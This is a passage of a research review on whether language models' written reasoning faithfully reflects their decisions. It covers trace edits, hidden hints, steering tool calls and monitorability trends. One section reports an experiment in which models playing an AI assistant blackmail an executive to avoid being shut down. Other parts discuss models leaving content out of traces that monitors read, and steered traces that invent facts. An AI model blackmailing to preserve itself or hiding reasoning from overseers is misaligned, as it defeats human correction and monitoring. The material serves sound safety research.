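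Propagation rates were identical under all four versions only because Jia and Mu did not ask the judge to reconsider those cases. Better evidence comes from two people who labelled 500 continuations without seeing the original labels. They always agreed on whether the error had propagated. After they settled their other disagreements, their labels matched the published ones 96.2% of the time on that distinction, but only 76.0% of the time when all three responses were counted separately. The published rates of self-correction are therefore probably too high, and only the distinction between propagation and the other two responses is fairly reliable.

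In a random sample from the human study, annotators found propagation in 24% of continuations from BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% under the published labels. The automatic scoring had marked some correct answers wrong when they were words or option letters. The annotators' rates were 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the order of the three sets is unchanged, but the 40.9% in the table is probably too high.

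Labels also affect what researchers can conclude from hidden states. Jia and Mu trained probes to predict Gemma's response from its states around the altered step. A probe trained on the keyword rule's labels was 99.9% accurate, while the same kind of probe trained on the judge's labels for the same states was 75.0% accurate. The rule's labels partly reflected which edit the researchers had used, and the first probe had learned to recognise the edit.

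Steering activations along a probe's direction did not change the response at any strength tested, across 11,556 generations. Steering along eight directions at once changed the response in 14 of 57 cases of error propagation. A model's hidden states thus somewhat predict whether it will follow a false step, but simple steering along the same directions mostly fails to change whether it does.

### A model trained to reason

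Jia and Mu repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on text written by its reasoning model R1. Errors propagated in only 5.1% of continuations on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. The model was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets, so the pattern in the other two models suggested it would be easier to mislead. Jia and Mu suggest that training for reasoning makes a model more likely to check its work.

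The location of the edits may also explain the low rates. This model writes a long reasoning trace between special markers and then a shorter solution for the user, and the researchers altered steps in the solution. If the original trace was still in context, the model could copy from a complete and correct derivation. The low rates would then show that the solution matters little once the reasoning is done, but they wouldn't show how the model responds to an error inside the trace.

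The comparison has other weaknesses. Jia and Mu kept only solutions with at least four steps, which left 1,603 continuations and favoured longer and more structured answers. They also always took the model's most probable next token, which they expect lowered its accuracy, whereas DeepSeek's own tests use some randomness. An unusual mix of questions may explain why the rate was lower on MMLU than on GSM8K.

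### Edits with a known wrong answer

A model can give a wrong final answer without having used the false step, and it can use the false step and still give the right answer. In the logic example above, following the false claim would have given "True and False", which is also False, so the final answer could not show whether Gemma followed the edit.

Jia and Mu offer some evidence that the models used the altered text. Words found only in the edit appeared more often in continuations that went wrong than in those that bypassed the error. A stricter test would use edits that lead to one particular wrong answer, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did with their chains of made-up names. With Qwen3-4B, hidden-state edits produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, somewhat less often than text edits.

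Their control tests help interpret that figure. When they altered the hidden states for the underlying fact in the prompt, so that the model reasoned from a changed fact throughout, it gave the predicted answer 83% of the time, which is roughly the most the method could achieve. When they instead inserted a name from an unrelated problem, one that did not occur in the prompt, the model gave that name as its answer only 1–15% of the time. This suggests that the model was not merely repeating whatever the researchers inserted when it gave the predicted answers.

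The gap between the two kinds of edit was widest on the easiest problems. With two names to look up, text edits produced the predicted answer 20.2 percentage points more often than hidden-state edits. With six names, the gap was 6.6 points.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did not find the difficulty pattern that Jia and Mu reported. For Qwen3-4B, the success rate of hidden-state edits stayed between 75% and 79% at every chain length. For the weaker Qwen3-1.7B, it fell as chains got longer, so the written steps mattered less on harder problems. But the two experiments make problems hard in different ways. A longer chain adds more equally simple lookups, and the model has nothing to recall from training about a made-up name. Many MMLU questions are hard because the model is uncertain about a fact, and a confident false statement may determine its answer. Propagation can therefore rise with the model's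 uncertainty even if it does not rise with the number of steps.

### Testing only correct traces

Jia and Mu kept 7,691 of 11,390 questions, discarding those that Gemma got wrong or answered in too few steps. Ye and colleagues also kept only correct answers, and describe this as standard practice. Keeping only correct answers makes errors easy to count, but the resulting rate will not hold for a model's traces in general if the model depends on its trace more or less when it answers correctly than when it doesn't.

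Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive the size of the bias. Let C be 1 if the model's original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the model responds to an edit as it should. Then

bias = P(A = 1 | C = 1) − P(A = 1) = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when A and C tend to occur together. The bias is zero if A and C are unrelated or if the model never makes a mistake.

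The measurement used generated arithmetic problems for which a program could compute the right answer both before and after an edit. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered 51.5% of 1,000 original problems correctly. It responded correctly to the edit in 50.7% of all cases, and in 58.1% of the cases where its original answer had been right. It therefore did both on a share of 0.515 × 0.581 ≈ 0.299 of the problems. If the two had been unrelated, the share would have been 0.515 × 0.507 ≈ 0.261. The difference, 0.038, is the covariance, and dividing it by 0.515 gives a bias of 7.4 percentage points. Among the problems it had originally got wrong, GLM-5.3 responded correctly to only about 43% of edits.

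Three other models with imperfect accuracy also had positive gaps, of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the two smaller gaps could be due to chance. Keeping only correct answers favours shorter problems, and the resulting differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, but the rest is unexplained.

These figures do not apply directly to experiments on traces, because Pan and Pan edited the problem rather than the model's reasoning. They changed one intermediate value, presented the result as a new task and checked whether the model solved it. A model that solves one arithmetic problem is likely to solve a similar one, so a positive covariance is unsurprising. Subtracting 7.4 points from Jia and Mu's results would therefore not be a valid correction, and the bias there may not run in the same direction.

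Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions may instead exaggerate the effect of difficulty. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4. Llama's accuracy of 40.8% on MMLU would imply that it knew about 21% of the answers and guessed another 20% correctly. Almost half of its correct traces would be lucky guesses, compared with about 11% for Gemma, whose accuracy was 74.8%. A false statement might easily change a guess. Real models rarely guess so evenly, but some of the 62.8% propagation in Llama's MMLU traces could come from questions it guessed on rather than solved.

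Jia and Mu reply that selection biases the results in the same direction at every level of difficulty, so comparisons between levels still hold. But the bias isn't equally strong at every level, because luck accounts for a larger share of correct answers on harder questions. Researchers can avoid this problem by using edits with a known target and counting how often the model moves to that target, even when its original answer was wrong. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane could have done this, but they kept only correct, properly formatted runs, which left 224 of 250 problems for Qwen3-4B and only 120 for Qwen3-1.7B.

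### Problems that no longer need written working

If a model's dependence on its trace varies with how hard it finds the task, the difficulty at which models start to need the trace should rise as they improve. AISI's results in mathematics without written working suggest that it has risen, from six-minute problems to 40-minute ones for GPT-6 Astra. 凤凰网科技 notes that both figures estimate the problems' difficulty, not how long the model ran. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they expected.

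*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* separately estimates how well the model does without a reasoning trace, using a wider set of tasks that includes logic puzzles and chains of lookups. It uses the 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15–40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly everything in several of the tests. Leaving those tests out gives 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it removes the tasks the model did best on. The same researchers had earlier forecast, from data up to April 2026, that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

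Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, before any training to reason. Developers measure progress at this stage by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each actual next token)

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a written trace. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for this link and urges all leading developers to publish the figures. Developers also aim for lower perplexity in pretraining, so models may depend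 less on their traces even if nobody sets out to make them harder to monitor.

The OpenAI study found that some architectural changes have a similar effect. According to press reports that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers several times before producing a token. Looping lets the model do more of a long calculation before writing anything.

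The study also measured how well a model can control what it writes in its trace when told to. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this ability. AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models that were explicitly told to omit content, and did not report how often models do so in ordinary use. If a model leaves out a step it used, editing the visible text cannot test that step.

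These findings suggest that the mathematics problems on which Gemma bypassed almost every error would be a poor test of a leading model in late 2026. That model would probably bypass the errors too, and the result would reveal little about how it handles errors in problems near the limit of its ability. Jia and Mu tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the boundary for much larger models is unknown.

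A model that can solve a problem without a written trace might still follow an error in one. AISI measured what models can do without writing anything down, while Jia and Mu measured what happens when the written text is wrong. In the experiments with made-up names, the more capable Qwen model depended on its written steps more than the weaker one did. Testing whether leading models follow errors in their traces requires altering those traces, which the developers of many closed models do not allow, so outside researchers mostly have to work with models whose weights they can download.

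## Replacing sentences while a model decides whether to blackmail

A model can correct a wrong sum in its trace by redoing it. A choice about how to behave has no correct value to recompute, so an altered sentence might influence it more. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to prevent its shutdown. The scenario was adapted from experiments by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic.

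The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles email at a consulting firm. At 4:53 p.m. it receives a batch of messages revealing that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at 5 p.m., that only he can stop the wipe, and that he is having an affair he is desperate to hide. The model has a private scratchpad and instructions to consider what its situation implies "for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". It must then answer the emails that need a reply.

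The researchers used four models with downloadable weights: Qwen-32B, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations at every sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six classes: acceptance, professional appeal, deception, whistleblowing, veiled threats and explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence in the traces by function, such as assessing the situation, spotting leverage, making a plan or expressing a wish to survive.

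### How much one sentence matters

To find out what a sentence contributes, the researchers resample the trace from just before it and compare the outcomes with those of continuations that keep the sentence. The measure comes from Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here Sᵢ is the sentence, A is the outcome when it stays, and A′ is the outcome when the model writes another sentence, Tᵢ, in its place. The sign ≉ means "not similar in meaning to". D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

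D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a) / Q(a)]

The sum runs over the possible outcomes a, and the result is zero if the sentence makes no difference. As an invented example, suppose the model blackmails Johnson in 80% of continuations with the sentence and 60% without it, and otherwise sends a polite appeal. The importance is then 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.10. The measure is never negative, so it does not show whether the sentence encouraged or discouraged blackmail.

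The condition on Tᵢ is needed because a model often replaces a deleted sentence with a near-copy, and those cases don't show the effect of losing the original. Software turns each sentence into a vector and treats two sentences as different if their cosine similarity is below the median for the dataset. This rule is crude because it counts about half of all pairs as similar, regardless of meaning.

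Bogdan and colleagues tested two ways of measuring which sentences matter, using 20 traces from hard mathematics problems. When they stopped the model and made it answer immediately, as Lanham and colleagues did, calculations mattered most. Plans and expressions of uncertainty mattered more under resampling, which lets the model continue writing, because a model that loses a calculation but keeps the plan will usually redo the calculation.

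A sentence can be important in this sense and still be easy to replace. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compared continuing a trace from a given point with starting over with the same total compute budget. Only 1 of 178 test cells had a point in the trace whose value a fresh start could not match.

### Ideas that return after deletion

All the kinds of sentence in the blackmail traces were about equally important by the basic measure. Macar and colleagues thought this was misleading, because the model could drop an idea and bring it back a few sentences later. They therefore measured each sentence's resilience. They deleted the sentence, let the model continue, and searched the new text for the closest match. If the match was similar enough to the original, they deleted it too and repeated the process from there. Resilience is the number of rounds the idea survives.

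This leads to a stricter measure of importance, which uses only continuations where the idea never returns:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

Self-preservation sentences, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance on the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the blackmail rate were 50%, a divergence of that size would mean a change of two to four percentage points. Two random samples of 100 drawn at the same 50% rate would diverge by about 0.01 on average, so these scores are compatible with no effect. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to threaten Johnson with exposure, scored higher.

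One likely reason for the difference is that a plan adds more to what is already in the prompt than a sentence about survival does. When the researchers delete a sentence about survival, the emails and instructions still give the model a reason to avoid the wipe. A plan adds the choice of blackmail over several other possible responses, and the sentences after it work out the details.

The low scores for self-preservation are more convincing because the category included plans that stressed survival, which one would expect to matter. The researchers also inserted self-preservation sentences into traces, and the blackmail rate barely changed. However, those traces had all originally ended in blackmail, so there may have been little room for an increase.

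The high scores for planning are harder to interpret. A model might give up on blackmail for an unrelated reason, such as turning to another email. That continuation will contain no blackmail plan, so the stricter comparison includes it, and the missing plan looks like the cause of the better outcome. Selecting continuations by what the model wrote later can therefore exaggerate how much a plan matters.

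In the conference abstract of *Thought Branches*, the researchers conclude that self-preservation sentences do not meaningfully drive blackmail. The paper's discussion more cautiously presents this as a null finding and allows that the model's hidden states may not match what the trace says. A model could try to preserve itself without writing that it wants to. The experiment does establish that deleting the stated motive changed the trace much more than the decision, so a monitor should not assume that "my primary goal is survival" explains the blackmail that follows it.

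### Inserting doubts and objections

The researchers also tried to discourage blackmail by adding short sentences to the traces. These expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, mentioned consequences, suggested an alternative, called for a pause or questioned the approach. The sentences came from four sources:

- The researchers wrote some by hand.
- They took some from other models' traces.
- They took some from the same model's traces, but from a different context.
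- They resampled the rest, by having the model write many candidates at the point of insertion and keeping those closest to the intended meaning.

Only the resampled sentences are on-policy edits. The researchers inserted sentences at the five most important positions in each trace, and a language model then compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it. They also ran the experiment with whistleblowing as the harmful action.

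| Source of sentence | Blackmail: plan changed | Acknowledged | Ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Acknowledged | Ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by hand | 64.7% | 10.7% | 24.5% | 78.5% | 7.5% | 14.0% |
| Another model | 64.2% | 9.7% | 26.1% | 70.5% | 3.8% | 25.7% |
| Same model, other context | 62.0% | 10.3% | 27.6% | 77.8% | 4.5% | 17.8% |
| Resampled | 67.4% | 21.1% | 11.4% | 87.4% | 5.5% | 7.1% |

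The models ignored resampled sentences at most about half as often as the other replacements. In the blackmail scenario, though, a resampled sentence was only about 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to change the plan.

The final decisions differed much more. Off-policy edits had almost no effect, while resampled sentences often had large effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. The pattern was similar when the researchers chose the positions to edit at random. Hao and colleagues had removed Einstein from most lists by inserting a reason, but their insertions also included an order, unlike the edits here.

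Most of the difference must therefore arise after the first 128 characters, perhaps because the model returns to its old plan. A changed plan is also not necessarily a better one. In one printed example, the model is considering how the wipe depends on Johnson's passcode when the researchers insert "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then considers exploiting the affair by reporting it to his superiors, which counts as a plan shift but is hardly the kind the insertion was meant to produce.

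### Why resampled sentences had larger effects

In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues suggest that a model ignores or overwrites an off-policy sentence because it treats the sentence as "not me" or "not relevant". These are different explanations, and the evidence for the first is weak.

If a model rejected foreign sentences because it recognised them as foreign, it should be able to detect edits to its trace. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered half of the traces they gave to four open models and asked the models which ones had changed. The models did no better than chance without a warning that edits were possible, and usually only slightly better with one, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the trace. They were no better at spotting edits to their own traces than to other models'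 traces.

When Napa and colleagues told the models that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, the models found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. They had much more trouble detecting an inserted step that was on topic but did not follow from the rest. This suggests that they were noticing irrelevance rather than recognizing that they hadn't written the step. However, a model can respond to an edit without reporting it, as Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes did with inserted arguments.

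The blackmail experiment is evidence against a simple version of the "not me" explanation, in which the model discounts inserted sentences because they aren't in its own style. Sentences taken from the same model's other traces are in its style, yet they had little effect. The researchers also had an AI agent write insertions while it could see how likely the model was to produce each token. These were still less effective than resampled sentences, so a high probability is not enough for an insertion to match the effect of resampling.

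Another possibility is that the resampled sentences conveyed more than the meaning the researchers chose them for. The model receives only a sentence's words, so if a resampled doubt has a larger effect than a hand-written one, the difference must come from what the words mean at that point in the trace.

The printed examples suggest that the resampled sentences are more specific than the hand-written ones. Judging by the order in which the researchers list them, a hand-written pause reads "Wait, let me think about this more carefully", while the resampled one reads "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess", which proposes an action that could replace blackmail. In the alternatives category, the hand-written sentence only mentions considering a different approach, while the resampled one starts to describe one involving the new board. The similarity filter also let through sentences without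 the intended meaning. "Is there an action required for that?" counted as thinking about consequences, though it only asks whether an email needs a reply.

Researchers could separate fit from content by rewording each resampled sentence to make the same proposal in words the model would be unlikely to use. If the effect persisted, the proposal would be responsible. They could also write specific alternatives by hand instead of general doubts. Until someone runs these tests, the results show that resampled insertions work better in these two scenarios, but not that they do so because they are on-policy.

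The advantage of resampling is also less clear in mathematics. When the researchers repeated the experiment on competition problems, the model ignored 32.3% of resampled insertions and 9.2% of hand-written ones. Hand-written sentences also changed the plan more often (in 64.7% of cases, against 55.1%), although resampled ones scored slightly higher on average for the size of the local change (3.84 out of 5, against 3.49). Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on context. A prompt to check one's work makes sense almost anywhere in a calculation, whereas a general doubt about "this action" may not refer to anything when the model is halfway through a list of emails.

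### Hints that the trace never mentions

Deleting and inserting sentences can test only the causes that someone has written down, but experiments with misleading hints can detect causes that the trace leaves out. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models such as GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions with cues that pointed to a particular answer. The models often switched to that answer and justified it without mentioning the cue. Yanda Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models also often fail to mention hints that change their answers.

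Reasoning models mention hints more often than earlier models did. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) told models that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. In one case, a model that had correctly identified the Mississippian culture as the temple-mound builders switched to the Hohokam. In some runs it wrote that it should respect the professor's choice, and in others it said only that the Hohokam were known for building mounds. When the hint changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the version of DeepSeek without reasoning training. When the cue was a black square beside the suggested option, DeepSeek-R1's rate was only 25%.

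*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models had followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged the hint. Such figures depend heavily on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the overall rate of acknowledgement was 69.7% according to one automatic classifier and 82.6% according to another.

A hint that the trace doesn't mention can affect the answer directly or by changing the wording of the trace. Bürger and colleagues left the same two possibilities open for the effect of a patient's sex.

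### Moving a trace to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues separated the two by moving reasoning traces from prompts with the professor hint to prompts without it. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B each multiple-choice question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points, and for each they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the prompt, inserted the first sentence of the trace, and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end of the trace.

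The more of the trace the researchers transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The prompt no longer contained the hint, so the bias had to come from the text of the trace. The model also did not immediately recognise the reasoning as flawed. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning", in which a hint slightly changes many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across all their traces, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the prompt included a hint.

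An independent rerun, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, gave the same traces to two smaller models. The table shows how often each model gave the hinted answer.

| Model that continued the trace | No trace inserted | Whole trace inserted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (original results) | 30.3% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7% | 92.5% |
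| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.6% | 77.1% |

The figures for the original model cover 28 questions that both experiments used, and those for the smaller models cover 36. The rerun also revealed duplicates in the source data, where 47 entries contained only 38 different questions, so the original sample of 40 may contain fewer than 40 different questions.

Traces written without a hint were about as persuasive as those written with one. Traces that led to the correct answer raised the 1.5B model's share of correct answers from 33.4% to 90.7%, and Qwen3-1.7B's from 36.4% to 84.1%. When a trace contradicted an answer Qwen3-1.7B already favoured, the model usually kept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. A biased trace therefore seems to work like any other trace, by leading the model towards the answer the reasoning supports.

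Some of the rise in hinted answers was inevitable, because the researchers had selected traces that ended in the hinted answer, and a complete trace normally states its answer or comes close. Even without a hint, the original model gave the hinted answer about 30% of the time, and transplanting traces from those runs would also produce a rising curve. Comparing the two sets of curves would show how much the hint added and where. The transplant alone is good evidence that the text can carry the bias, but weaker evidence about how a hint's influence builds up.

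Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, divided the effect of an unmentioned hint into a direct part and a part that passes through the trace:

direct effect = p(hinted answer | question with hint, old trace) − p(hinted answer | question, old trace)
indirect effect = p(hinted answer | question, new trace) − p(hinted answer | question, old trace)

The model wrote the old trace without the hint and the new trace with it. On three sets of questions, the professor hint had an indirect effect on all three small chat models, often about as large as its direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was an answer in the question's metadata, and the indirect effect was larger when the hint was a pattern of black squares. For the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning that the trace the model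 wrote with the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

They also argue that a hint may be missing from a trace because the trace is incomplete, and that sampling more traces can reveal it. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor was close to 90%. If every trace had the same independent chance of mentioning the hint, 13% would be enough to produce that figure (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), so someone who read only one trace would usually miss it. Extra samples hardly helped with metadata or black squares in the small models. Their automatic judge detected mentions unreliably, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. However, two of their other tests gave the same results when they kept only traces without any of the hint's words.

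The results on the two routes differ between hints, but all these experiments show that a reasoning trace can carry a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. Removing a hint from the prompt after the model has started reasoning may therefore not undo its influence. Deleting one suspicious sentence may not undo it either if the bias is spread over many sentences.

Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern without an artificial hint. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job, presenting each résumé under names typical of Black or white women and men. Models almost never mention race or gender when reasoning about such decisions. The researchers chose eight résumés on which the decision varied, generated 500 reasoning traces for each combination of résumé and name, and grouped the sentences by meaning. They then used resampling to find which groups affected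 the decision. On one résumé, sentences saying the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points, while sentences saying the question was only whether to interview raised it by 6.2 points.

Sentences that favoured an interview tended to appear more often for Black women than for white men (r = 0.25). In a separate regression, differences in which kinds of sentence appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between the two groups, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Because the regression did not alter any traces, it is weaker causal evidence than the resampling. This kind of bias is hard for monitors to detect because a statement about a candidate's languages or experience can be accurate even if the model makes such statements more often for one group, and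 a reader can discover that difference only by comparing many traces.

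## Shifting a tool-use decision before the reasoning starts

Researchers can also alter a model's hidden states and see how this affects the text. In April 2026, Esakkivel Esakkiraja and colleagues did this for the decision whether to call a tool, which is easy to score. A tool is a function, such as a weather lookup, that the model calls by writing its name and arguments in a set format. Given a request and a list of tools, the model reasons, then either calls a tool or replies in words.

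The researchers tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Zhipu's GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. When2Call tests whether a model recognises when not to call a tool, and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests how well it calls tools. The researchers concluded that reasoning models can encode a choice of action before they start reasoning in text.

### Predicting the call before the trace

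The researchers trained linear probes to predict the final action from hidden states at several points, starting just before the first reasoning token. They scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals a simple probability:

AUROC = P(a random "call" example scores higher than a random "no call" example)

A probe that guesses at random gets an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. Suppose a probe gives three calls scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two non-calls scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The call scores higher than the non-call in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

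Before the trace began, the AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. It dipped about 5–10% of the way through the trace and then recovered. The prediction made before the trace matched the prediction of a probe at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time.

The model may still have access to its decision during the dip. A trace often opens by restating the request, and the hidden states at those tokens may mostly hold what the model needs for the next few words. Information about the decision can remain at the end of the prompt, where later tokens can still attend to it. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found a similar pattern in decisions about whether to refuse a request. In four reasoning models, the hidden states of eventual refusals and eventual compliances were far apart at the first thinking token, closer together through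 the middle of the trace, and far apart again at the end.

### Pushing the model towards or away from a call

To test whether the early signal influences the action, Esakkiraja and colleagues built a steering vector from the hidden states before the trace:

v = mean(h | call) − mean(h | no call)
h′ = h + αv

The table shows how many of 100 held-out examples changed action when α was positive (towards a call) or negative (away from one).

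| Model | Benchmark | Size of α | Pushed towards a call | Pushed away from a call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 12 | 62 | 45 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 12 | 53 | 26 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 12 | 21 | 11 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 30 | 79 | 58 |

Steering along an unrelated direction changed no decisions, so general disruption did not cause these flips. GLM-Z1-9B seems much easier to steer on BFCL than on When2Call, but the steering was also two and a half times as strong on BFCL.

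In all four settings, pushing towards a call worked more often than pushing away from one. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) offers a possible reason. It traces the decision to a default tendency to call, which the agent's instructions create and the meaning of a request can suppress. If these two models work the same way, a push towards a call only has to remove that suppression.

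In all eight conditions, the examples that flipped also had longer traces before any steering than those that did not. For example, when the researchers steered Qwen3-4B towards a tool call on When2Call, the unsteered traces averaged 420 tokens for the examples that flipped and 158 for the rest. If trace length is a rough sign of how unclear a model found a case, steering mostly changed close decisions.

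### How the trace came to support the new action

In one example, a user types "play baby Shark" and Qwen3-4B has a tool that sets the volume but none that plays music. Without steering, the model reasons that it can't play the song and tells the user it has no access to audio playback.

With α = 12, the trace starts from the same facts, identifying the volume function and describing the request as "about playing music, not adjusting volume". Next comes "Wait, maybe", followed by the suggestion that the user wants the song and the available function is for volume, and then the conclusion that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100". The model then makes that call, although the request did not mention a volume.

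Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compared each steered response with the ordinary one and assigned the change to one of six categories. They agreed on 62% to 93% of examples, depending on the condition. Two judges choosing at random among six categories would agree 1 time in 6, not 1 in 36 as the paper states. The table counts the flipped decisions on which the judges agreed, combined across both steered models and both benchmarks.

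| Change in the trace | Pushed towards a call | Pushed away from a call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invents facts, values or user intentions | 108 | 4 |
| Notes an obstacle, then dismisses it | 48 | 0 |
| Hedges and re-evaluates much more | 0 | 29 |
| Wavers between the two actions | 4 | 32 |
| Argues smoothly for the other action | 1 | 23 |
| Total | 161 | 88 |

Esakkiraja and colleagues describe the traces as rationalising the flip. This description fits the pushes towards a tool call better than the pushes away from one. When pushed towards a call, the model invented support or explained away an obstacle in 97% of the flipped traces. When pushed away, it invented something in only 4 of 88 traces, and in most it hesitated until it gave up on the call.

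Part of this difference follows from the actions themselves. A model that calls a tool without the necessary information has to make up the missing values, which the judges' instructions counted as invented support. A model that declines can ask for more details. In one such case, a user wanted a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton. The steered trace raised the concern that the tool might also need a state, grew to 2.87 times its ordinary length, and ended with the model asking for a fuller location. The concern is excessive but not a false claim. The judges also knew which way the researchers had steered the model, which might have influenced their labels.

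Some reasoning traces changed a great deal while the decision stayed the same. When asked for the weather in Quintana Roo, a Mexican state, Qwen3-4B called the weather tool both with and without steering against the call. But the steered trace was 3.57 times as long, and in it the model questioned whether the tool accepted states and whether the user meant Cancún. Someone reading that trace would think the decision was much closer than the outcome suggests.

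*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) had reported similar false claims in the reasoning of ordinary chat models. When one model was steered to accept an implausible sentence about sport, its reasoning included the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct, but the model still gave the steered answer. Those cases show more clearly that steering can change the answer without acting through the written reasoning, because the written premises did not support the answer. In the Baby Shark example, the trace contained reasons for the call, so the call may have depended on it.

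### Did the model decide first?

The hidden state just before the trace depends only on the prompt and the model's weights. If the model calls the tool in six of ten runs of the same prompt, this state is still identical in all ten. A probe on this state therefore measures how well the prompt, as the model has processed it, predicts the action. It cannot distinguish a decision from a strong tendency that usually persists through the trace.

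Some prompts make the action obvious. If a user asks for the weather and the model has a tool called get_current_weather, it will nearly always call the tool, so the AUROC would be high whether the model decided at once or worked it out in the trace. Ri and colleagues similarly note that some requests may be so clear that deciding whether to refuse is trivial for a model.

A text-only baseline shows how much of the probe's success comes from the request alone. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared hidden states with a text encoder given only the request. On one benchmark, the encoder identified the right tool about as well. They also shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's choice even though the request stayed the same. For Gemma 3 4B, the tool predicted from hidden states matched the choice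 made under the current order 172 times and the choice made under the other order 75 times, so the hidden states carried some information about the model's own choice. For Qwen3-4B, one of the two models that Esakkiraja and colleagues studied, the prediction matched each choice 76 times. These tests covered which tool to call rather than whether to call one, but the Qwen3-4B result shows that a probe can appear to read a decision when it is tracking the request.

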